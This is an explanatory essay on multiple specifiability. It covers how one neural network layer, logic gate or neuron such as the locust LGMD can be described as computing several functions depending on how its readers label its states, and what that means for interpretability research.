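# Multiple specifiability in neural networks: one network, several functions, different readers

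## What it means to say that a network computes a function

An artificial neural network transforms numbers through a series of layers, and several later units often take the same layer as their input. For example, a small network might receive two digits, each 0 or 1, from which its first layer produces two numbers. One later unit combines those numbers to output 1 when both digits are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is the logical function AND. Another combines the same numbers to output 1 only when exactly one digit is 1, which is exclusive or (XOR). Does the first layer compute one function or two?

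Philosophers had raised a similar question about other devices. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, call a physical system multiply specifiable when, roughly, its behaviour can be described equally well as computing two or more different functions, and they apply the idea to logic gates and nerve cells. The question matters in practice for artificial networks because researchers now examine the insides of trained networks and report that a certain part computes a certain function. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define this field, mechanistic interpretability, as the study of a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. Whether there is one right translation matters to this work.

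### Units, layers and thresholds

A unit is the smallest working part of a network. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. In symbols, following the lecture slides in Stanford University's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

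The output is the unit's activation. A layer is a group of units that take the same inputs and work in parallel, and a hidden layer lies between the network's input and its final output. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights, usually by starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. The people who trained a network therefore know the task they trained it for, but not what each unit does.

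The simplest activation function is a threshold, where the unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum exceeds a cut-off and 0 otherwise. Course notes from the University of Washington describe a unit with weights of 1 and 1 and a cut-off of 1.5. It computes AND, since only 1 + 1 exceeds 1.5. With the same weights and a cut-off of 0.5, it computes OR.

No choice of weights and cut-off makes the unit compute XOR. Suppose some choice did, with cut-off t. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so t must be at least zero. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit outputs 1 for (1, 1), where XOR requires 0. Computing XOR with units like these requires a hidden layer.

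Many later networks replace the threshold with a function called ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Two ReLU units are enough for the first layer of the opening case. Call them P and Q:

P = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Digits | P | Q | AND unit (Q) | XOR unit (P − 2Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
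| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ReLU makes a difference only for the digits 0, 0, where the sum inside Q is −1 and the ReLU turns it into 0. Without that step, P − 2Q would be 2, and the XOR unit would be wrong.

These weights are hand-picked, but trained networks can have the same arrangement. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one to six output units, one for each logic gate the network had to learn. All the output units shared the hidden layers.

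One answer to the opening question is that the layer computes a single function, which pairs each input with the two numbers P and Q. AND and XOR are then computed by larger parts of the network, each made up of the layer and one of the later units. This answer is correct but rarely what people want to know. A hidden layer in a large model pairs one list of thousands of numbers with another, and a table of those pairs would explain very little. Researchers want to say that the layer computes AND, or that it determines whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and for that they need a translation from activations into such terms. Méloux and colleagues require an explanation to contain both an algorithm and a mapping from the activations of a unit, or a group of units, to values such as 0 and 1. Once a translation is included, it is again an open question how many functions the layer computes.

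### The residual stream

Sharing a layer is normal in the networks behind current language models. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use an architecture called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Two kinds of block work on these vectors. Attention blocks, each made up of several attention heads, move information between token positions. MLP blocks (for "multi-layer perceptron") process each position separately, using a hidden layer of units like those described above. The original transformer used ReLU for these units.

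Neither kind of block replaces the vector. Each works out an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the steps of one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation. Here h stands for the vectors that enter the layer:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The result, h″, enters the next layer. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and all the updates from earlier blocks. This running sum is the residual stream, an idea that Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced.

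A block therefore cannot send its output only to the next block. In a transformer with twelve layers, whatever the first MLP block adds to the stream becomes part of the input to 22 later blocks and to the final step that predicts the next token. A later block may use only part of its input. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 study of two language models, found that the models write features into small subspaces of the stream (a few of the vector's many directions) and that later layers read them from there. Two blocks can therefore receive the same vector and depend on different parts of it.

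### Function and algorithm

Fresco and colleagues understand a function broadly, as a set of ordered pairs. It fixes which output goes with which input, and nothing else. XOR, for instance, is just the four pairings in the last column of the table. An algorithm is a particular series of intermediate steps that yields a function, and a function can have many algorithms. Here are two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates, for inputs A and B:

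- Work out "A or B" and "A and B". Output 1 if the former is 1 and the latter is 0.
- Work out "A and not B" and "B and not A". Output 1 if either is 1.

The two methods agree on all four inputs, so no test of inputs and outputs alone can distinguish them, but their intermediate results differ. The or/and method produces 1 and 0 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The "and not" method produces 1 and 0 for one of these inputs and 0 and 1 for the other. In the toy network, P is 1 and Q is 0 for both inputs. These values don't preserve which digit was the 1, which is enough to rule out the "and not" method from that point on.

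In one network that Méloux and colleagues trained on XOR, more than one formula passed the same test. In this test, the experimenter replaces a unit's activation with the one it has on a different input and checks whether the output changes as it should under the formula. One formula combines NAND ("not both") and OR using AND, and another combines AND and NOR ("neither") using NOR. The same hidden unit counts as NAND under the first formula and as AND under the second. These may not really be two algorithms, since the second formula is the first with both intermediate results inverted. Settling that requires a rule for when two descriptions of the steps amount to the same algorithm, and the measurements do not supply one.

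Cognitive scientists have long drawn a similar distinction. In 1982, David Marr proposed analysing an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and how the physical hardware carries them out (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Grouping the choice of representation with the algorithm is awkward if, as Fresco and colleagues argue for logic gates, changing which physical state counts as "true" can change the function itself.

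### Circuits and readers

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers think produces some behaviour. Definitions vary in strictness. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka require the smallest part of the network that performs the task. Méloux and colleagues count any part that contains a path from input to output. They then measure the circuit's error, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit, run on its own, gives a different output from the whole network.

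Induction heads, a much-studied example from transformers, are a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, they make B more likely to be predicted as the next token. *Gears-Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how the earlier head writes information about a token into the residual stream and the later head uses it to find where to copy from.

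A reader is anything that takes a layer's activations as input. The later head is a reader of what the earlier one wrote, and the AND and XOR units in the toy network are readers of the layer that contains P and Q. A reader can also be outside the network, such as a probe, which is a small model, often a simple statistical classifier, that researchers train to predict some property from another network's activations. Barez and colleagues mention probes for parts of speech, syntactic structure and gender.

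An outside reader, such as a probe on P and Q, could easily learn OR, because P − Q equals 1 when at least one digit is 1, and 0 otherwise. But nothing in the toy network uses OR. The probe's success would show that the layer carries enough information to work out OR, which is a weaker claim than that the network computes it.

### What a claim that "this circuit does X" involves

Someone who says that a circuit in a trained model "does X" has usually answered two separate questions, which function the circuit computes and which algorithm it uses to compute it. Answering one does not settle the other. A researcher may be certain that a network computes XOR without knowing the steps it takes. Even a researcher who knows every weight and activation of unit Q still has to choose between describing its function as AND or NAND, depending on whether a reader treats Q's activation of 1 or of 0 as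 "true".

Philosophers have concentrated on the question about functions. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* asks what determines the computational identity of a physical system that computes several mathematical functions at once. Fresco and colleagues argue that when data suggest a group of nerve cells computes a function f, it would be hasty to conclude that this explains the animal's behaviour, because the same cells might equally be computing another function g. The scientist needs an extra step, such as studying the neighbouring structures. In an artificial network, the obvious neighbours to study are the readers.

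Interpretability researchers have put more effort into the question about algorithms, and into the further question of where in the network a computation happens. Barez and colleagues discuss the claim that a certain MLP block retrieves factual knowledge about Paris. The experiment behind such a claim may have found a real causal pathway but missed others, so it is hard to tell whether the block is sufficient for the behaviour or only one of several mechanisms that together produce it.

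This matters in practice because researchers rely on such claims when they edit and monitor language models, and a description that fits one reader can mislead them about another. For example, an engineer might decide that Q computes AND and set it permanently to zero to remove that ability. The AND unit would then always output 0, as the engineer intended. But the XOR unit's output would change from P − 2Q to P, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four inputs. If the next unit counts anything above 0.5 as a 1, the network would now compute OR instead of XOR.

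## Multiple specifiability: one device, several functions

Logic gates raise the same question as unit Q but are simpler, because an engineer can list everything a gate does. Fresco and colleagues start from such a list, which they call a grounding function. It pairs a system's physical inputs with the physical outputs they produce, all given as quantities such as voltages or water pressures, with no meaning attached.

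The first three columns below give the grounding function of a gate called G. "Low" means 0.2 to 0.7 volts and "high" means 1.0 to 1.5 volts.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | With high as 1 | With low as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

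The last two columns are labellings. A labelling assigns each physical quantity, such as a high voltage, the same symbol wherever it occurs. G computes AND if high voltage counts as 1 (true), and OR if low voltage counts as 1.

In the general case, given by their Definition 3, a physical system is multiply specifiable if it has a grounding function with at least two labellings, in the same symbols, that are logically non-equivalent, meaning they give different values for at least one input. G qualifies because it pairs (0, 1) with 0 under one labelling and with 1 under the other. The labellings must use the same symbols because otherwise anyone could get a "second function" out of any gate by writing T and F instead of 1 and 0.

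A device can have several grounding functions, since a more precise instrument than an ordinary voltmeter would produce a finer list. But Fresco and colleagues treat the choice of list as a scientific hypothesis about the device, so evidence can count against it. They warn that dropping this restriction would bring us close to the implausible view that every object computes everything.

They draw a stronger conclusion from Definition 3, arguing that neither labelling of G is privileged and so it is indeterminate which function G computes. On this view, no fact about the gate itself settles the matter. They trace the underlying observation to the engineer Ralph Slutz in about 1950. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the definition alone, which says that two labellings exist. Someone could accept that and still hold that one of them is correct.

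### Dual and self-dual functions

AND and OR are duals, meaning that swapping every 0 and 1 in the table for AND, in both the inputs and the output, gives the table for OR. The dual of XOR is the function that gives 1 when its two inputs are equal.

A negation gate is not multiply specifiable in the way that G is, because both labellings describe the same function. Negation maps 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, and exchanging the symbols gives the same two pairs. Fresco and colleagues call such functions self-dual.

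A function is self-dual if opposite inputs give opposite outputs. With two inputs, (0, 0) is the opposite of (1, 1), and (0, 1) is the opposite of (1, 0). The outputs for (0, 0) and (0, 1) therefore determine the other two, so only four of the 16 possible functions are self-dual. These four copy or negate one input and ignore the other. The other twelve are not self-dual, a count Fresco and Miłkowski also give in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*. These twelve include every two-input gate that uses both its inputs.

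The same reasoning works for any number of inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ rows in the table, which form 2ⁿ⁻¹ opposite pairs, and a self-dual function leaves one free choice per pair. This gives Theorem 1 of Fresco and colleagues, for Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1:

share of n-input functions that are self-dual = 2^(2^(n−1)) / 2^(2^n)

For n = 2 the share is 4 in 16, or a quarter. For n = 5 it is 65,536 in about 4.3 billion, or one in 65,536.

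In these figures, a gate like G counts as two functions. Fresco and colleagues also prove a version for circuits, in which each pair of duals shares one circuit. With two inputs there are ten circuits, six of which are multiply specifiable, and the proportion again rises with the number of inputs.

They use the theorems to answer the objection that indeterminacy affects only small, uninteresting devices, and the answer succeeds, because size alone clearly doesn't remove the problem. But the theorems count all functions equally, and nearly all five-input functions are arbitrary lists of 32 outputs that nobody would build a device or train a network to compute. The functions people want may be quite unlike a random sample.

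For example, a computer can add binary numbers column by column with a circuit called a full adder, which takes two digits and the carry from the previous column. Its sum digit is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and the carry it passes on is 1 if at least two are. Flipping all three inputs flips both outputs, so both functions are self-dual, although only one in 16 three-input functions is. Fresco and colleagues claim only to have shifted the burden of proof to anyone who thinks that the functions of interest to cognitive scientists are exceptions. The full adder suggests that this burden can sometimes be met, and the theorem does not help predict what trained networks will compute.

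Engineers can build a full adder from XOR, AND and OR gates. Swapping 0 and 1 changes the function of each gate but not that of the complete circuit. Fresco and colleagues note that a circuit made only of self-dual parts is always self-dual, but the full adder shows that a self-dual circuit can also have parts that are not self-dual. Someone who knows which function a circuit computes may therefore still have to choose between descriptions of its gates.

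All of this assumes that inputs and outputs share one code. If high counts as 1 at the input of a negation gate and low counts as 1 at its output, the gate pairs 1 with 1 and 0 with 0, as a plain wire would. A single code makes sense in an electronic circuit, where the output voltage of one gate is the input voltage of the next. It is less obvious for a neural network, where each unit's activation could have its own code. The earlier choice between AND and NAND for unit Q depended on this freedom, since it changed the code for Q's output but not the code for the digits. Exchanging 0 and 1 in both codes would turn AND into OR instead.

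### Moving the boundary between states

G has two states, and the only question is which of them to call 1. With three states, there is a further choice. Fresco and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, a system with two inputs and three voltage ranges: low (1–3 volts), middle (3–5 volts) and high (6–10 volts). It outputs a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if both are low, and a middle voltage in every other case. To describe this system with only two symbols, one has to put the middle range together with one of its neighbours. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows are enough:

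| Inputs | Output | Middle counts as 1 | Middle counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| middle, middle | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| middle, high | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The system computes OR if the boundary lies between low and middle voltages, and AND if it lies between middle and high. High voltages count as 1 and low voltages as 0 in both cases, so moving the boundary does not swap true and false. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, distinguish this regrouping of states from relabelling them. Fresco and colleagues leave open whether regrouping is a different kind of indeterminacy, but note that Definition 3 covers it either way, because the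 system has two non-equivalent labellings.

Regrouping can connect functions that relabelling cannot. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a three-state device that gives a high output when exactly one input is high, a low output when both inputs are low, and a middle output otherwise. It computes XOR with one boundary and OR with the other. XOR and OR are not duals, so no exchange of true and false would turn one into the other. In Shagrir's original example, as Dewhurst presents it in *Individuation without representation* (2016), two three-state gates work side by side on the same inputs. With the boundary in one place, one gate computes AND and the other XOR, which together add two binary digits. With the boundary in the other place, both gates compute OR, so they no longer add the digits. Theorem 1 does not count any of these cases because it concerns only the exchange of 0 and 1.

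The physical behaviour of a device rules out some descriptions, however, even where it allows several. Suppose someone groups low and high together as 0 in the system from the table and counts middle as 1. Two low inputs then give 0, while one low and one high input give 1, although both input pairs are now labelled (0, 0). This grouping doesn't define a function, because the same input has two different outputs.

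Unit P in the toy network is a similar case. Its activation equals the number of 1s among the two digits. If activations above 0.5 count as 1, P computes OR, and if only those above 1.5 do, it computes AND. A later unit could apply either cut-off.

### A box that adds or multiplies

Many physical quantities, like most activations, vary smoothly instead of falling into separate ranges. Fresco and colleagues imagine a closed box with two inputs and one output, all continuous quantities such as voltages. An investigator divides each quantity into tiny segments, labels the segments with decimal numbers, and finds that the output's number is always the sum of the inputs' numbers, which means that the box adds.

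But the investigator could have used another scale. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so if the input numbers are treated as logarithms, the box multiplies. A table in Papayannopoulos and colleagues shows this by replacing each number x with 2ˣ. The adding description's inputs of 2 and 3 and output of 5 become inputs of 4 and 8 and an output of 32 in the multiplying description. The two functions are not equivalent, since 1 + 1 is 2 and 1 × 1 is 1.

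Fresco and colleagues argue that the box does not only add, even though 1 volt and 2 volts give 3 volts. To say otherwise, they argue, confuses the accumulation of voltage with the addition of numbers. Voltages are not numbers, and nothing in the box requires a number to be proportional to the voltage it labels. The proportional scale may be simpler, which could be a reason to favour addition, but people have built instruments around the logarithmic one. On a slide rule, as Papayannopoulos and colleagues mention, the user adds two lengths and reads off a product, because the maker has marked the lengths on a logarithmic scale. Fresco and colleagues also think that part of a neuron in the locust's visual system is a living example of such a box.

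### Multiple realisability and underdetermination

Philosophers have long discussed roughly the reverse case, multiple realisability, in which different devices compute the same function. Fresco and Miłkowski mention the IBM 709 and IBM 7090, which had exactly the same logic diagrams, although the 709 used vacuum tubes and the 7090 used transistors.

Devices that share a function can also compute it by different algorithms. A recurrent network, for example, reads a sequence one item at a time and carries some numbers over from each step to the next. Suppose two such networks learn to report whether a sequence of up to ten digits contains an odd number of 1s. One might keep a single value that flips whenever it reads a 1, while the other counts the 1s and checks at the end whether the total is odd. Multiple specifiability, by contrast, involves one device with several functions.

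A device can be an example of both. An engineer can build a gate that behaves like G out of water pipes, with high and low pressure in place of voltage, and that gate would also be AND under one labelling and OR under the other. Labels make both phenomena possible because they leave out the physical details. This lets people describe a water gate and an electrical gate in the same terms, and it also means that more than one description can fit the same gate.

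Underdetermination is a shortage of evidence. Suppose someone tests an unknown gate on three of its four possible inputs and gets 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0). The gate could be OR or XOR, and testing it on (1, 1) will show which. No further test can decide between AND and OR for G, because its table is already complete and both functions fit every row.

The two problems are not always easy to separate. Bowker (2022), in *Introducing new work on indeterminacy and underdetermination*, calls the relationship between them an open question in philosophy. *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* (2022) argues that the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also give them rational grounds for choosing one computational description of a system. This is compatible with what has been said about G if the new evidence comes from outside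 the gate, since more measurements of G itself would only repeat the table.

### Is either labelling privileged?

Dewhurst proposes to avoid the problem by doing without labels and identifying a device's computation by its physical structure alone. He compares a gate like G, working with 0 and 5 volts, with its mirror image, which outputs 0 volts only when both inputs are 0 volts. Either gate could serve as an AND gate in a suitable circuit. But when one input is 0 volts and the other is 5, the gate like G outputs 0 volts and its mirror image outputs 5. An engineer can therefore tell them apart without deciding which voltage means "true", and Dewhurst thinks this is enough to identify the computation each performs. He argues the same way about Shagrir's three-state gates, whose full table of voltages is fixed however anyone groups the states.

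Fresco and colleagues object to this proposal's consequences. It implies that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one compute different functions, and so do two electrical AND gates if one works between 0 and 10 volts and the other between 50 and 100. Worse, they say, some AND gates and OR gates would compute the same function. Two copies of G would be an example if high means true in one copy's circuit and low means true in the other's.

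Dewhurst could accept the last of these consequences, because he separates the computation a gate performs from the logical function people use it for. The first is harder for him. He admits his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two physical systems ever perform the same computation, and he is unsure how best to respond. He considers letting experts decide which physical properties matter, for example voltage but not temperature, or simply accepting the conclusion.

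Fresco and Miłkowski think this concession is unnecessary. They count two devices as computationally equivalent if they process the same number of distinct states, have the same number of processing units, and preserve the same relations between input and output states. A difference of a hundredth of a volt then doesn't matter, and an electrical gate can be equivalent to a hydraulic one. This seems right, but it brings back the choice that Dewhurst wanted to avoid. Whether a water gate is equivalent to G or to G's mirror image depends on whether high pressure corresponds to high or low voltage, and nothing in either gate determines this. Fresco and Miłkowski accept that equivalent devices may each still be usable for AND or for OR.

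Dewhurst agrees that the physics of G doesn't settle whether to label it AND or OR, but he denies that this choice has anything to do with computation. Applied to a neural network, his approach would mean going back to a bare table of activations.

Others have tried to single out one description of a gate by looking at how it is used. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, connects a single gate to two touch sensors and a robotic arm. In one arrangement, the arm moves if either sensor is pressed, and describing the gate as OR explains why. In another, the arm moves only if both are pressed, and describing the gate as AND explains why. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent, such as pressure on one side of the arm, determines which function the gate computes. The philosopher Frances Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference is causal. A pressed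 sensor sends a high voltage in one arrangement and a low voltage in the other, and once someone has specified how the gate behaves under each, its computation is fully determinate.

Egan's reply is convincing about the complete arrangement, where the wiring explains every movement of the arm without reference to what the voltages represent. But it doesn't privilege either labelling of the gate on its own, because it relies partly on facts about the sensors. Curtis-Trudel (2022), in *The ~In~Determinacy of Computation*, takes a related view. As Bowker summarises it, a system performs a determinate computation only relative to a scheme that pairs its physical states with mathematical values. G determinately computes AND relative to one scheme and OR relative to the other. This is consistent with neither labelling being privileged, though it makes that claim sound less alarming.

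A simpler response would be to say only that G computes "AND or OR". Fresco and colleagues call this description con-dis, for "conjunction or disjunction". They grant that it still predicts what the gate does, but reject it as an explanation because it is less informative than either function alone, and because a scientist who settled for it would stop investigating too early. The complaint about information is only partly fair. "AND if high is true, OR if low is true" leaves out nothing about G itself, but it doesn't specify which of the two codes the surrounding circuit uses. An investigator can find that out only by examining the parts that supply G's inputs and use its output.

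## How surrounding mechanisms select one of the functions

Neuroscientists have studied the surroundings of one nerve cell in the locust, the lobula giant movement detector (LGMD). Fresco and colleagues use this cell as their main example of how the parts around a device can select one of the functions it computes.

The LGMD responds to objects on a collision course with the animal. Its firing rate (the number of electrical pulses, or spikes, per second) rises as the object approaches, peaks, and falls just before the collision. Gabbiani, Krapp and Laurent (1999), in *Computation of Object Approach by a Wide-Field, Motion-Sensitive Neuron*, recorded from the neuron that the LGMD drives. In each animal, activity peaked at a fixed delay after the object reached a threshold angular size (the angle it takes up in the field of view). The delay was between 15 and 35 milliseconds, depending on the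 animal. In one locust the threshold was 17 degrees and the delay 25 milliseconds, whatever the object's real size or speed. Locusts also flex their legs at a fixed delay after the peak, presumably to prepare for a jump.

### How the LGMD multiplies

Jones and Gabbiani (2012), in *Logarithmic Compression of Sensory Signals within the Dendritic Tree*, describe two sets of inputs to the cell. About 15,000 excitatory synapses respond to the speed of moving objects, and about 1,000 inhibitory synapses respond to an object's size. The cell might add these two signals or multiply them. Fresco and colleagues treat this choice as an ordinary case of underdetermination, which further data could settle. Sums of the two signals did not fit the recorded firing rates, but a product did:

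firing rate ∝ θ′ × e^(−αθ)

Here θ is the object's angular size, θ′ is how fast that size grows, α is a constant, and ∝ means "is proportional to". As the object approaches, θ′ rises and e^(−αθ) shrinks, so their product rises and then falls.

The formula also explains why the threshold is fixed. The product peaks when the two effects balance, at θ″/θ′ = αθ′, where θ″ is the rate at which θ′ increases. For an object approaching at constant speed, θ″/θ′² = 1/tan(θ/2), so the peak comes when tan(θ/2) = 1/α, whatever the object's real size or speed. A threshold of 17 degrees corresponds to an α of about 6.7, with θ in radians.

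The proposed mechanism for the multiplication uses logarithms, as a slide rule does:

θ′ × e^(−αθ) = e^(log θ′ − αθ)

The cell's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, take roughly the logarithm of the speed signal. The cell then subtracts a signal that grows with size, and the zone that generates spikes exponentiates the result.

The evidence is more direct for some of these steps than for others. The subtraction has to take place in the LGMD itself, but in a rival model the inhibition that matters during an approach acts earlier, on the cells that feed the LGMD. Gabbiani's group tested this by showing locusts an approaching object against moving backgrounds. A slowly moving pattern, which mainly triggers the earlier inhibition, reduced firing only until the object reached about 24 degrees on average. A fast pattern, which triggers inhibition in the LGMD, silenced the cell after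 about 40 milliseconds, even close to collision. When the group used a drug to block the LGMD's own inhibitory inputs, the cell fired more strongly and its firing peaked later.

The group also measured the voltage near the spike-generating zone and found that firing rate rose almost exponentially with it. The evidence for the logarithmic compression is less direct. Jones and Gabbiani combined recordings from several stages of the visual pathway with a computer model of the cell, and in their simulations the compression arose between the synapses and the spike-generating zone. They present this partly as a prediction for future experiments.

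Researchers also disagree about where the nonlinear step happens. *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks*, as its title indicates, attributes it to the network that feeds the LGMD. If that is right, the locust is a poor example of a part that adds logarithms, although such a part could exist elsewhere.

### Why the summing zone stays indeterminate

Fresco and colleagues focus on what they call the merge zone, where the excitatory and inhibitory signals meet. It resembles the adding and multiplying box of the previous section. The table below uses invented numbers for three moments of an approach. The multiplying description replaces each number x with 2ˣ.

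| Moment | Excitation | Inhibition | Adding description | Multiplying description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | 3 | −1 | 3 + (−1) = 2 | 8 × 1/2 = 4 |
| middle | 5 | −2 | 5 + (−2) = 3 | 32 × 1/4 = 8 |
| late | 6 | −4 | 6 + (−4) = 2 | 64 × 1/16 = 4 |

Addition and multiplication both fit the merge zone at every moment. The experiments favoured multiplication for the cell as a whole, but Fresco and colleagues argue that the results do not determine which function the merge zone computes. They say that the upstream mechanism (the compressing dendrites) and the downstream mechanism (the spike-generating zone) together "tap off" multiplication rather than addition. With different surrounding mechanisms, the same zone could serve as an adder. Fresco and colleagues mention the response to receding objects as a conceivable case, but do not claim that the locust's brain works this way.

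They describe the two functions as adding and multiplying the object's size and speed, which simplifies the biology. On the adding scale, one input is proportional to size and the other is the logarithm of speed. On the multiplying scale, one input is speed and the other is an exponential of size. Each scale transforms one of the quantities nonlinearly, which if anything strengthens the case that neither scale is the natural one.

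It is less clear that the locust's behaviour depends on multiplication in particular. In the table, the sum and the product both peak at the middle moment, because exponentiation never changes which of two numbers is larger. If the escape response depends only on when the firing rate peaks, a signal proportional to the sum would trigger it at the same time. In that case, the evidence for multiplication comes from the shape of the cell's output over time, not from the animal's behaviour.

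### The Massive Multiple Specifiability hypothesis

Fresco and colleagues suggest that many neural structures throughout the brain may each serve several purposes, because different surrounding mechanisms use different functions that the same structure computes. They call this the Massive Multiple Specifiability hypothesis. An event might switch one set of surrounding mechanisms on and the others off, or all of them might work at once. Either arrangement would save resources, since a brain could take on a new task without growing a new structure.

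They call the hypothesis speculative and say they aim to articulate it, not to provide empirical evidence for it. They also expect tests to be slow, since studying the LGMD alone took more than 20 years.

A convincing test of multiple specifiability in the brain would require finding a structure with one grounding function and two users that read it in different codes. Evidence that one brain area contributes to several tasks would not be enough, because the area might compute the same function every time, as a calculator does whether its owner is working out taxes or a recipe.

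*Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, which Fresco and Wolf wrote with Marc Artiga in 2024, describes such a structure in an imaginary plankton. The animal has two light sensors that each distinguish between no light, dim light and bright light. Its visual system sends an "upward" signal if both sensors detect bright light, a "drift" signal if neither detects any light, and a "sideways" signal otherwise. One downstream mechanism responds only to "upward" and so uses AND. Another responds to both "sideways" and "upward" and so uses OR. The example shows that the hypothesis is coherent, but not that any real brain works this way.

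In 2019, Semedo and colleagues reported recordings from V1 and V2, two areas of the monkey visual cortex. V2 receives much of its input from V1. The researchers found that trial-to-trial changes in V2's activity were related to only a few patterns of activity across the V1 neurons, and these were not the patterns that varied most within V1. They called this small set of patterns a communication subspace and proposed that brain areas might use such subspaces to send signals selectively.

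This is evidence that V2 uses only part of V1's activity. The hypothesis also requires two mechanisms to obtain different functions from the same structure, and the finding doesn't identify any function that V1 computes. A second area that used other patterns in V1 would not be enough, since each area might be using a different part of the structure. The relationship is also statistical, so it does not by itself establish that the V1 patterns cause the changes in V2.

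### Are the surrounding mechanisms indeterminate too?

Saying that neighbours select a part's function leaves open what selects the neighbours' functions. Suppose an engineer connects the output of gate G from the previous section to a negation gate. The pair computes NAND if high voltage counts as 1 and NOR if low voltage does. The larger circuit's function is as indeterminate as G's was, and adding another gate may only repeat the problem.

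Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, use this regress to object to every account on which interaction with the environment selects a computation. A measuring device can interact with a system in several ways at once, for example electrically and gravitationally, and each interaction links a different property of the device to a different property of the system. Choosing the system's relevant property therefore requires first choosing the device's, and if a second device is used to make that choice, its own relevant property must be chosen too. They think the regress ends only if some physical states of an observer's brain are identical with mental states. In that case, a laptop runs a word processor, rather than some other program, relative to what its user experiences.

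Their argument allows any grouping of states, while Fresco and colleagues require the choice of grounding function to be a scientific hypothesis. That requirement gives a reason to set aside gravity when studying a logic gate, but it doesn't help with the NAND/NOR circuit, where everyone agrees that voltage matters and the only dispute is which voltage to call 1.

Fresco and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the regress may fail in two situations. One is where the surrounding structures do not compute anything. If the wires end in touch sensors and a robotic arm, for example, people can describe what happens without 0s and 1s. Although "the arm moves only if both sensors are pressed" sounds like AND and "the arm stays still if either sensor is unpressed" sounds like OR, they state the same fact, so the choice between labellings is only a choice of wording.

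In the other situation, the entire system is self-dual. This makes the function of the whole determinate, but not necessarily the functions of its parts, as with the full adder in the previous section.

Where neither situation applies, Fresco and colleagues accept that the best available claim may be relative: given that the surrounding mechanisms compute f, this part computes g. Such a claim can still be informative and testable. In the toy network from the first section, the AND unit copies Q. If an output of 1 means "true" for both, Q computes AND. People choose the code for a trained network's inputs and outputs, so claims about the whole network have a starting point that claims about brains lack, but that code does not automatically apply to the network's hidden layers.

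### The wider context

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks a device's immediate context settles which function it computes. Fresco (2021) explains in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation* that, for an animal, Piccinini's context reaches only as far as the sensory receptors and muscle fibres. Fresco and colleagues also rely on surrounding mechanisms, but they deny that these remove the indeterminacy, because a second set of mechanisms could use the same part for another function at the same time.

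Shagrir objects that the immediate context sometimes doesn't select one function. He connects a gate with three voltage ranges, like the one in the previous section, to a robotic arm that stays still, moves part of the way or moves all the way. Whether the gate computes AND or OR then depends on whether partial movement counts as "movement", and the arm behaves identically in both cases. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* discusses Piccinini's reply that a device usually performs its maximal task, the one that uses all the distinctions among its states. The gate would then compute a three-valued function. The paper's counterexample is a computer's arithmetic unit, which in many contexts does not use all its capacities. But Piccinini's answer seems right for Shagrir's arm, because the three-valued description leaves nothing out. A two-valued description becomes useful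 when some later mechanism ignores one of the distinctions.

Fresco extends the context into the outside world. He imagines two kinds of rodent with the same subsystem, which receives a hunger hormone and a visual signal of food. A hopping mouse looks for food only when it is hungry and sees some, so its subsystem computes AND. A golden hamster, which hoards food, looks for it when it is hungry or sees some, so its subsystem computes OR. On Fresco's view, each animal's way of life determines which function its subsystem computes.

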